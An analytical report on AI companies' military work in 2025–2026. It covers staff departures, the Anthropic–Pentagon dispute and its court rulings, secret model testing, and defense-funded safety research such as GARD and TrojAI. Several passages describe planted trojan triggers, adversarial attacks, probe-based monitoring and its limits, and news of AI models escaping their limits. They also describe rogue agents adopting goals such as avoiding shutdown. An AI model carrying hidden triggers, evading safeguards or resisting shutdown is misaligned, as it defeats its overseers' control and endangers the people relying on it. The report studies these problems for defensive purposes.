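At least four people publicly left OpenAI or Google over military work between March and October 2026. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned in March. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, described in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* spending two months trying to prevent the Pentagon contract before leaving. The researcher Andreas Kirsch and the engineer Sofia Liguori left Google DeepMind in October. Biddle (2026) noted in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Liguori objected to current military contracts, not speculative dangers of future AI.

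Kirsch's reasons included future dangers. Kirsch told the BBC that Google's oversight was too weak for classified military work and for developing superintelligence safely, according to a Chinese summary of the BBC's report, *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* ("I am ashamed of my work"; 王, 2026). Google replied that it reviews all its public-sector contracts against its AI principles, gives employees safe ways to raise concerns and prohibits retaliation.

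The true number of such departures is probably higher. Liguori said that a contract in principle barred her from ever criticizing Google, and that colleagues were afraid to speak. People under similar terms may leave without giving a reason. The BBC also spoke to others who were about to leave.

Four resignations, or even forty, would be few compared with the roughly 1,000 signatures at Google. This is consistent with the earlier CSET survey, in which respondents most often said they would avoid working on a battlefield project if their employer bid for one, and very few considered resigning or protesting in public. An engineer may quietly transfer to another team, or a graduate may never apply to a company with military customers, and such avoidance leaves no public record. In the same survey, people who said concerns about the Pentagon had affected their careers mostly mentioned choices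 about where to work and which projects to join.

General-purpose models make it harder to avoid military work in this way. The CSET experiment assumed that an engineer could accept the weather forecasts and turn down the headsets. An engineer who makes Google's Gemini models better at reasoning improves them for every customer, including military users on networks the engineer cannot see. Even in 2020, only 17 percent of respondents always knew who was funding their projects. Many AI researchers can now choose only between employers, and most large American ones have Pentagon contracts.

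### Hiring, pay and clearances

Public data on hiring are much weaker than the survey data. No published series seems to track how many AI researchers move into defense companies each year, or how their pay there compares with pay at civilian employers.

The available figures come from recruiters and job advertisements. In Israel, defense technology companies increased hiring by 20 percent and raised salaries while other technology companies cut staff, according to recruiters' data in The Jerusalem Post's *As AI hits software sector, defense-tech flourishes*. This fits the labor-market model, in which military demand raises pay. But layoffs elsewhere also made engineers easier to hire, and Israel has been at war. In October 2026, large defense contractors were advertising one research scientist job for every 1.4 software developer jobs, according to Haddow's *Defense primes advertising one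 research-scientist role for every 1.4 developer roles* (2026). That article is sponsored content, and job advertisements don't show whether anyone took the jobs or where they had worked before.

Some of the job moves are within the defense industry. Aviation Week's *Disruptors Are Coming After Defense And Space Talent*, an opinion piece, argues that newer companies can use stock to attract young engineers from Lockheed Martin and Boeing. If so, drone start-ups in a hiring boom could fill some of their new jobs with engineers from older defense companies rather than people from civilian AI.

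Individual researchers have also moved from civilian AI to defense. The chief scientist of Helsing, a German company that makes AI-guided drones, used to be a co-managing director of Facebook AI Research. Helsing's researchers still publish at major AI conferences, so researchers who join a weapons company do not always stop publishing.

Citizenship limits how many people can make such a move in the United States. In the CSET survey, 81 percent of those who gave their citizenship were American. So even in this group, all of whom worked at companies in the United States, roughly a fifth would generally be unable to get a clearance. That share is probably higher among recent PhDs, since so many of them come from abroad.

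The Pentagon is also trying to recruit technical staff directly. In June 2026 it announced the "War Force", a program in which young technical recruits serve for two years (Tucker, 2026, *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation*). In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the reserve: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research chief. These part-time appointments hardly change the number of researchers, but they give a few companies closer contact with the Army.

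Meanwhile, the Pentagon cut the office that checks whether new weapons work under realistic conditions. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 94 employees to 46. It is unclear how many of those who left were AI specialists, but the office normally helps decide whether an AI-guided weapon is reliable enough to use. Recruits on two-year terms could not easily replace people who had spent their careers learning how weapons tests go wrong.

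Job records also miss people who start doing military work without changing employers. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes contract documents that The Intercept won in a lawsuit. They show AI companies agreeing to build prototypes for the military and exchange information with it. An engineer who spends half the week on such a prototype still appears in employment data as an employee of OpenAI or Google.

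### Safety researchers

None of these surveys reports the views of AI safety researchers separately. O'Donovan and colleagues' data would allow a rough check. About 4 percent of the 3,718 people who described their greatest worry about AI, or around 150, named alignment and control. Researchers could compare their answers on military funding with everyone else's, although people who worry about alignment do not necessarily work on it.

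Safety researchers could be either less or more willing than their colleagues to do military work. Many chose the field because they worry about powerful AI without adequate oversight, which is also what Turner and Kirsch objected to. But just over 40 percent of CSET's respondents said they would be more willing to work on Pentagon projects if the Pentagon made stronger commitments to safety, and nearly half saw the chance to influence it as a benefit. A safety researcher could reasonably decide that military AI will exist anyway and that testing it is the most useful job available.

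Even a few departures could matter because safety teams are small. Five resignations would remove a tenth of a team of 50. The company would lose people who test its models. Open research might gain if they joined a university or nonprofit and published, but they would probably lose access to the company's unreleased models and so be unable to continue some of their work.

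## Cases since 2025: AI companies and military customers

### The July 2025 contracts

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO, 2025). The companies were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which an AI model carries out a multi-step task with little supervision. Albon (2025) noted in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the Pentagon did not name the missions involved.

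The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of contract records through its lawsuit. According to Biddle, they show that the companies' prototypes were meant to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for uses from combat to logistics. The prototypes later became the basis of the AI tools on the Pentagon's classified networks.

All four agreements are closer to joint development than to an ordinary software sale because they also provide for a two-way exchange of information. A company that buys a chatbot subscription will probably never speak to the people who train the model. Under such an agreement, an intelligence unit could tell the developer's engineers where a model makes mistakes in sorting reports, and the engineers could adjust it. But the records are incomplete and heavily redacted, and by September 2026 the government had released papers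 on a classified deployment only for OpenAI. It is unclear whether the work has changed the models that the public uses.

### Models that refuse less

Some military work requires a model that refuses fewer requests than the public version, and Anthropic had made one before it signed the 2025 contract. The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, in March 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for Claude Gov users were looser than its commercial terms and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

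Monitoring also differs between the two versions. Anthropic's safeguards on the commercial version of Claude check for harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. The monitor on Claude Gov only records a risk score for each prompt, and Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts. If Claude Gov made a dangerous mistake on a military network, Anthropic would learn of it only if the Pentagon or a contractor reported it. Without such a report, the company's safety researchers could not look for the same fault in the commercial version.

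According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), an updated version of OpenAI's contract described "OpenAI Mission Models" as national security models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI replied that this version was a draft, that it had rejected the wording and that the final contract does not include it.

The evidence conflicts on whether the document was the signed contract. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation after The Intercept contacted OpenAI. The Pentagon later stated that the phrase appears in no active contract with the company, but neither the Pentagon nor OpenAI had released the final text. The records show that the Pentagon wanted such models,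 but not that OpenAI agreed to provide them. The contract that OpenAI signed on February 27, 2026 for classified networks has a section with the same heading, "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models", but the government blacked out everything under it.

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief scientist of the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably meant few safeguards or none. Her reading is reasonable, but the released pages don't define the term or list the requests the Pentagon had in mind.

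Some civilian customers also want fewer refusals. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with it to fix this. An epidemiologist may routinely ask how a virus spreads, though the same question could be alarming from a stranger. Developers would probably make less restricted versions for trusted customers even without a defense build-up. However, military secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check how the versions used by the military behave.

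### The dispute with Anthropic

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the military use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human approval. The table lists later events in the dispute, based on the California court's order, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* and news reports.

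| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 9, 2026 | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders "any lawful use" wording in all contracts for AI services |
| February 24 | Hegseth gives Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept |
| February 26 | Anthropic publicly refuses |
| February 27 | President Trump tells all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products; Hegseth forbids military contractors to do any business with the company; OpenAI signs its deal for classified networks |
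| March 3 | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk |
| March 9 | Anthropic sues in California and in Washington, D.C. |
| March 26 | The California court rules for Anthropic at a preliminary stage |
| April 8 | The Washington appeals court refuses to suspend the designation before it |
| May 1 | The Pentagon announces classified-network deals with eight other companies |
| August 27 | The California court rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
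| September 25 | The Washington appeals court rules for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| October 13 | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

The Pentagon mainly argued that elected leaders and their commanders decide how the military fights, within the law, and that a supplier should not add limits of its own. In a March 2 memo, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, added the technical objections that a hostile supplier might disable or alter its model during an operation, and that the Pentagon would depend on a "black box" with possible hidden biases. Michael also told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to its limits, which an officer facing a swarm of incoming drones would hardly have time to do.

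Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, made a more moderate case for the government in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He thinks a company may criticize the government and decline its business. He objects when the supplier of an essential system reserves control over its lawful uses, because the military then can't be sure what it will be able to do with the system.

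Anthropic's argument was mostly about what its models can do safely. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Michael that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that existing law was not written for AI. For instance, an agency might lawfully hold thousands of separate records that no analyst has time to combine, but a model could combine them for millions of people. The company also said it had never objected to a particular military operation, and it repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

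Neither argument fully answers the other. A general may be the right person to order a strike and still not know how often the model mistakes a bus for a missile launcher. A developer's tests can help measure that error rate, but knowing it doesn't give the company the authority to decide what rate is acceptable in war. Khlaaf, a critic of unrestricted military AI, told The Intercept she was worried about private companies making decisions that are ultimately the state's responsibility.

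### Why two courts disagreed

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers, and considered whether it could also punish a company it did not want as a supplier. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic showed that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. The two restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

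Lin found that the only remaining reason specific to Anthropic was a lack of trust, which rested largely on the company's public criticism. She also thought the government had not behaved as if it feared sabotage. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions, which would have meant treating it as essential. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about a new draft contract, saying "we are very close here". Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair process and gone beyond what a 2010 law on military supply chains allowed.

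The Washington case concerned a second designation, made under a separate 2018 law. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a risk. It treated weighing a new technology's risks as the secretary's job. In May, the two judges in the majority had suggested that an unpredictable model and a lack of trust in its maker could be enough to justify the designation, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented.

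The wording of the laws may partly explain the difference. The 2010 law covers the risk of sabotage by an "adversary", while the 2018 law refers to "any person". The judges also differed on how closely a court should examine a decision about national security, especially during a war. In April the Washington court had contrasted a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company with the prospect of judges managing the military's supply of AI.

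Anthropic argues in its petition for a rehearing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. The designation under the 2018 law stands until the full court acts. Even if Anthropic won completely, the Pentagon would not have to buy from it again.

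Anthropic's military contract was worth at most $200 million, but the company gave the Washington court evidence that it might lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The larger figure reflects Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to defense. A bank or an aircraft maker with one military contract would have had to stop using Claude everywhere. Such an order could give the Pentagon influence over a developer that earns only a small part of its revenue from the military. Lin ruled this broad ban unlawful. If her ruling survives, a company that insists on a restriction risks losing government work but not most of its civilian customers.

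### The replacement deals

The eight companies in the May deals are Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that they agreed to let the Pentagon use their technology on classified networks "for lawful operational use". OpenAI says its agreement rules out autonomous killing and spying on Americans, but The Intercept found that the wording permits any use the government considers legal.

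Outsiders cannot judge what other limits the eight companies' deals contain. In July, Senator Warren's office complained in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the Pentagon had released no meaningful information about them. Some contracts could include useful safeguards, such as tests before a new version goes into service, but researchers have almost no information for comparing the companies' terms.

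On March 5 the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by about September 1. On September 10 Michael said that about 90 percent of classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). All the work on Maven, Palantir's targeting and command system, had moved months earlier.

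Michael also said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and no published test supports or contradicts him. In *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, Toh and Mullins (2026) still doubted in late October that the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. But the reports they cite on the difficulty of removing Claude are from March, which makes those reports weak evidence about the fall.

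The move, which took about half a year, shows how easily the Pentagon can replace one developer's limits with another's more permissive terms. Michael argued that, regardless of the dispute, relying on a single model had been a mistake because the leading company changes so often. Having several suppliers also leaves each with less bargaining power, including over safety.

### New rules for dealing with the companies

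The dispute was about one clause, but the administration issued several wider rules during 2026. The first was the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 9, which made "any lawful use" a standard contract term. In one section, the Pentagon promised to replace "utopian idealism" about responsible AI with "hard-nosed realism". Under the rule, federal law sets the limits on use instead of each company's policy. A developer that thinks a lawful use is too dangerous can now decline the contract or try to persuade Congress to restrict it, but it can't write an exception into the contract.

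An executive order of June 2 brought security agencies into the testing of commercial models. It instructs them to develop classified benchmarks for a model's cyber abilities, such as finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* explains that the NSA director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

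The order also called for a voluntary framework, due by August 1, under which developers could show the government a covered model early. The government would probably get access up to 30 days before the model's release to "other trusted partners", which could be well before its public release. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* quotes the order this way, and two other summaries agree, but Crowell & Moring describes access 30 days before public release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

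Three days later President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which tells the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) lists making AI systems robust, steerable and controllable among the memorandum's aims. Those are also aims of AI safety research. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that the memorandum pays only lip service to civil liberties.

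The memorandum also directs agencies to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the administration's policy, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). Repeatedly failing to deliver working software would be an uncontroversial reason to end a contract, but repeatedly arguing in public that models are unfit for certain weapons might also count, depending on who applies the rule. The law firm expects the Pentagon to rewrite its policy on autonomous weapons soon, which could widen the range of lawful uses that companies have already agreed to.

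The government can also use compulsory measures. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* points out that the June 2 order states that it creates no mandatory licensing, but an October analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, described the result as a licensing system in practice. Companies that saw Anthropic lose its best models for almost three weeks have a strong reason to join a voluntary program.

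On September 29 the White House presented another executive order, on "super intelligence", together with an industry accord. The vice president praised it as a way to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). This continued the June order's approach of having officials and developers settle safety measures between themselves.

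China is moving in a similar direction. On October 16, 2026, it proposed export restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, AsiaOne reported. The draft would cover installing a restricted model abroad but not using it through a website or an app. It exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases, but a laboratory with an unpublished method might have to ask whether publishing it counts as an export. China's commerce ministry said that one aim was to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would remain free to export.

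### Secret tests

The June order is public and sets out the basic rules for testing commercial models, including which agencies take part, what kind of ability they measure and how long the early access may last. The benchmarks are classified, however, and The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because a developer could train its model on published questions, which would make the scores meaningless, and a detailed list of cyber tasks might help attackers. These reasons apply less to other facts, such as how many models the government has tested, what a model must be able to do to become "covered" and how often a test has led a company to change something. Publishing these facts would let outsiders judge whether the program works without revealing the questions.

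The order would let the government share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". If officials shared them widely, university groups could learn about dangerous abilities from tests they could never afford to run. Independent researchers would know less about the newest models than the companies' own staff and the NSA if officials shared results only with developers. Nothing published so far shows which is happening.

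Testing for military use is also largely hidden. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies tested each new Claude model before the military could use it, and Anthropic did not supervise the tests. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's first joint AI center, criticized officials for not explaining how they test the four companies' models. He told DefenseScoop that when he led the center, he always discussed testing in general terms without revealing anything sensitive.

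Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that in early August the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures after AI models had escaped their limits, and that lawmakers criticized the strategy as "ad hoc". If the measures stay secret, a small developer outside the talks may repeat the same mistake.

A bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, would require companies with AI contracts of $100 million or more to tell the Pentagon about safety problems. They would have to report a theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) within 72 hours, and worrying behavior within seven days of finding that it is significant. They would also have to describe past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted on its own. The bill would use military purchasing power to obtain safety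 information that companies might otherwise withhold, though that information would go to the Pentagon. Congress has not passed the bill.

### Are companies publishing less?

Companies disclose less about their leading models than they did in 2024. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 on what they reveal about topics such as training data, computing and how people use their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

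Part of this fall comes from changes in the index. The 2025 edition added new questions and included some secretive companies, such as xAI, for the first time. The index also measures facts about products, so a company can score badly and still publish a lot of research.

The scores are also not evidence that the military is the cause. xAI, which has a Pentagon contract, tied for last place at 14 points with Midjourney, an image-generator company with no known military business. IBM, a government contractor for decades, came first with 95. Its openness may have less to do with defense than with its customers, which are mostly businesses whose lawyers want to know what went into a model.

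The timing of the best-known changes in publication policy suggests mainly commercial motives. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and methods, citing competition and safety. OpenAI banned military uses of its models until January 2024. In April 2025, three months before the Pentagon's contracts, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and had made approval harder to get. Google already sold cloud services to the military, so the timing doesn't rule out a military motive, but the researchers who spoke to the newspaper said the company wanted to protect its products from competitors.

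Anthropic's history is further evidence that military work and publication can coexist. The company obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and served intelligence and defense agencies from 2024. Over the same period it regularly published research on the effects of language models and campaigned for AI safety. A clearance covers particular projects and staff, so the rest of a large company can keep publishing.

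Commercial competition therefore seems to explain most of the secrecy about how companies build their models. Military customers add secrecy about the terms of use, the behavior of special versions, the results of government tests and what happens when people rely on a model in an operation. For alignment research, this added secrecy could matter as much as the commercial kind. A university group can study deception in an open model without knowing how Google trained Gemini, but it cannot find out from outside whether a special version that refuses fewer requests is also more likely to deceive its operators.

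The dispute with Anthropic suggests another way military customers could reduce open safety research. Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason for calling it a risk, and Lin found that the government's actions had discouraged others from speaking. A developer with a large military contract might now hesitate to publish a study showing that its model often misidentifies targets, since officials could treat the study as criticism. No public record shows a company withholding a paper for this reason. However, companies would probably make such decisions in internal reviews that outsiders never see, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. A better test would be to compare what teams with and without military projects at the same companies published before and after February 2026.

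## Safety research paid for by defense and security agencies

Defense and intelligence agencies buy AI from companies, but they also pay for research on making software and AI systems trustworthy. Much of this research is public. The main American funders are DARPA and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence agencies.

### Software with a proof of security

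DARPA's most successful work of this kind concerned ordinary software. In 2012 it began High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a program to protect drones and vehicles from hackers through formal verification. Engineers write a precise specification of what the software may do. They then construct a computer-checked mathematical proof that the code meets the specification for every possible input, including those that testers would not think to try.

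The HACMS teams used seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what each program can reach. Its developers had proved that its almost 9,000 lines of code do exactly what the specification requires. The teams installed seL4 and other specially written software on a small quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly without a pilot. DARPA then gave a team of hackers six weeks and access to a less important part of the helicopter's computer, but they could not reach the flight controls.

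The developers released the seL4 code and proofs in 2014, and the contractor Galois published programming languages for writing safer flight software. Anyone can check this work or use it in a car or a medical device. However, the proofs assume that the hardware works correctly, do not cover every program that runs on the kernel, and would not reveal a mistake in the specification.

HACMS is the best example of military money producing open safety tools, but it built on the main seL4 proof, which NICTA, an Australian research institute, completed in 2009 with mostly civilian public money. DARPA paid for the expensive next step of building verified software into whole vehicles and having experts attack them. DARPA (2024) lists HACMS alongside seven other programs on software security. One of them, which develops tools for designing protection into new systems, received $24.9 million in fiscal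 2018, according to DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019).

### Guarantees and explanations for systems that learn

Formal verification is much harder for a neural network, because nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian, for example, looks like. DARPA's Assured Autonomy program therefore combined several weaker methods. Researchers worked on proofs of particular safety properties, limits built into the learning process, and monitors that detect when a system's surroundings no longer resemble its training data. If a drone trained over desert flew over snow, such a monitor could detect the change and the drone could switch to a simpler controller.

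DARPA's Explainable AI program, which ran from 2017 to 2021, aimed to help users judge when to trust a model. An intelligence analyst, for example, needs to know why a model made a recommendation and when to ignore it. Eleven teams developed ways to explain models' decisions, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. About 12,700 people took part in their experiments.

The program's researchers had expected explainable models to be less accurate, but in some cases training a model to explain itself also improved its performance. They found no kind of explanation that suits every user, and the psychology team could not build the working computer model of explanation that DARPA had wanted. The teams released their code, papers and data in a public toolkit. The program ended before ChatGPT appeared, so its experiments provide little evidence about whether people can rely on the reasons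 that today's language models give.

The next table gives both programs' budgets. The last row is the total for the DARPA project that contained them.

| $ millions | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI | 17.4 | 18.8 | 26.1 |
| Assured Autonomy | 15.7 | 17.5 | 25.6 |
| All AI work in the project | 69.2 | 96.9 | 161.2 |

The request would have raised the two programs' combined budget by 56 percent in two years, but their share of the project would have fallen from 48 to 32 percent because DARPA was adding AI programs for other purposes faster. Later years are hard to compare because many programs moved to new budget lines. HigherGov's *Information & Communications Technology* shows no request for the larger line in 2026, for example, but this does not mean that DARPA canceled the work.

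### Open tools against deception

In 2018 DARPA announced more than $2 billion for new and existing AI programs, with robustness among the aims, according to DARPA's *AI Next Campaign*. One program that followed was Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). Attackers can make a model misclassify an image by changing it in ways too small for a person to notice, or confuse a camera system with a printed pattern, such as one on a T-shirt. When GARD began, most defenses worked only against particular attacks, and researchers often tested them in unrealistic ways.

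DARPA's *GARD* lists four public products: a testbed called Armory, a software library called the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a dataset for studying printed patterns, and a set of deliberately simple defenses for researchers to practice on. Armory lets researchers run the same attacks on different defenses and vary the conditions, so they can compare the results.

As with seL4, the military paid to extend work on the toolbox that others had begun. The toolbox started outside GARD as a way for academics to share code, and the program paid to develop it into a standard tool, according to DARPA (2021). Such funding is useful because academics get little credit for maintaining software, but a count of GARD's products overstates what would be missing without the program.

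GARD's manager told MeriTalk that cryptographers had learned technology improves when outsiders can attack it. The argument is notable coming from a Pentagon official because the NSA had earlier tried to control research on codes. The program's openness did not prevent military use. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that DARPA handed defenses from the program to the Pentagon's AI office in March 2024.

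### Hidden triggers in trained models

IARPA's TrojAI program, which started in 2020, addressed a problem closer to alignment. Someone who tampers with a model's training can plant a "trojan", a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. A model that detects network intrusions might pass every test and still miss any attack that carries the trigger. Many organizations use models that others trained, so the program looked for ways to inspect a finished model without its training data.

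*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main methods for detecting hidden behavior in a model. Weight analysis searches the model's internal numbers for statistical oddities. It is fast but works best when the model is small and similar models are available for comparison. Trigger inversion works backward to find an input that sets off the hidden behavior. It needs much more computing power but was arguably more successful, especially as models grew.

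The testing was unusually careful. Teams from universities and companies submitted their detectors as sealed software, and government testers ran them on models the teams had never seen. The testers had planted the trojans themselves, so they knew which models contained them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) hosted a public leaderboard, and IARPA released datasets that researchers elsewhere have used. Fewer outsiders took part than the organizers had hoped.

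One experiment tested whether linear probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, could recognize when a trojan was active. A trojan is a hidden trigger that makes the model give a planted response. The best probe for each trojan scored 0.935 on average, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Most probes reached nearly their full accuracy after the fourth of 32 layers, long before the model produced its answer. Scores averaged 0.998 when the planted response came directly after the trigger, but 0.865 when it could come anywhere later. The results are encouraging for monitoring, but an important limitation is that the researchers already knew the triggers and could train the probes on examples.

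Four detectors had perfectly separated clean language models from those with triggers that worked at least 95 percent of the time. In a second experiment, on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the detectors' scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. The sample was small, and detectors for an earlier group of question-answering models had lost little accuracy in a similar test. But a trigger that only sometimes works may be enough for an attacker who can try many times.

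False alarms were a persistent problem. Clean models can learn accidental shortcuts that resemble planted triggers, such as associating cows with grass. If one model in 1,000 has a trojan, and a detector catches 95 percent of trojans but wrongly flags 5 percent of clean models, fewer than 2 percent of the models it flags would have a trojan. Finding accidental shortcuts is still useful for safety, since they can make a model fail even if nobody attacks it.

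Reese and colleagues concluded that nobody can yet remove a trojan and be certain that it is gone. They also judged that large language models make the traditional detection methods obsolete, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. The program could begin work on these models only after Meta released the weights of LLaMA in 2023, and it did little or no work on reasoning models, agents, or models with more than seven billion parameters, a size that the leading models of 2026 far exceed.

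Publishing the failures may be as valuable as building the tools, because it warns the hospitals and banks that download models from the internet. A classified program could have reached the same conclusions without warning them.

### Programs begun in 2025 and 2026

DARPA's newer program on attacks, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is less open. DARPA invited proposals for it in March 2025. According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), earlier demonstrations took place mostly in laboratories, where researchers control the data. SABER is meant to create a team that attacks AI-enabled military systems under realistic conditions and reports their weaknesses.

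Only American organizations that can handle classified information are eligible for DARPA's SABER program, according to GrantExec's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*. The restriction is reasonable because a list of ways to fool a working military drone would help an enemy, but it also excludes most of the university groups that could take part in TrojAI. DARPA could reduce this loss by publishing the testing methods and keeping only the weaknesses secret.

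BAE Systems has a SABER contract worth $3.9 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). That is about 2 percent of the ceiling on each of the four contracts the Pentagon awarded to AI developers in July 2025. The SABER program as a whole is probably larger, since this is a single award.

AI Forge, by contrast, is meant to involve universities. DARPA runs it with the National Science Foundation and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to SamSearch's *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Program to Enhance National Security*, it covers interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model), control and resistance to attack. All three are central to alignment research. The program asked university researchers to submit information by June 22, 2026,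 an early step that does not guarantee grants. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on the forum LessWrong, welcomed the program as a way to get alignment research into government and military systems.

A third program, described in DARPA's *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)* (2026), concerns teams of AI agents that organize themselves without a central controller. In a related notice, DARPA mentions "rogue" agents that "might develop misaligned instrumental goals". An instrumental goal is one an agent adopts as a means to something else, such as avoiding shutdown so it can finish its task. DARPA wants each agent to have a control that keeps it in its role, and the team to keep working if one member fails or turns against it.

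This military funding call uses the language of alignment research, which is evidence that defense agencies do not ignore the subject. The same program would also develop the capability that makes the safeguard necessary, because agents that can carry out a mission while an enemy jams their communications may also be hard for their own commanders to stop.

### Reliable weapons and aligned AI

A reliable weapon and an aligned AI arguably pose the same problem. Both must do what people intended in untested situations, and a hidden fault in either may not show up until it matters. The table compares the military's interest in several problems with what civilian safety research would need.

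| Problem | Military interest | What civilian safety would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar conditions | Strong: drones meet new weather and terrain | Ways to check whether a model has learned the intended goal |
| Deliberate attack | Strong: enemies will try to fool or poison models | Ways to find harmful behavior that nobody planted |
| Predictable behavior | Strong: commanders must plan around it | Tests that a model cannot recognize as tests |
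| Limits on use | Weak: limits restrict the customer | Refusal of harmful requests, even from paying users |
| Risks to the public | Weak: mostly outside the military's mission | Research on fraud, dependence and accidents in civilian life |
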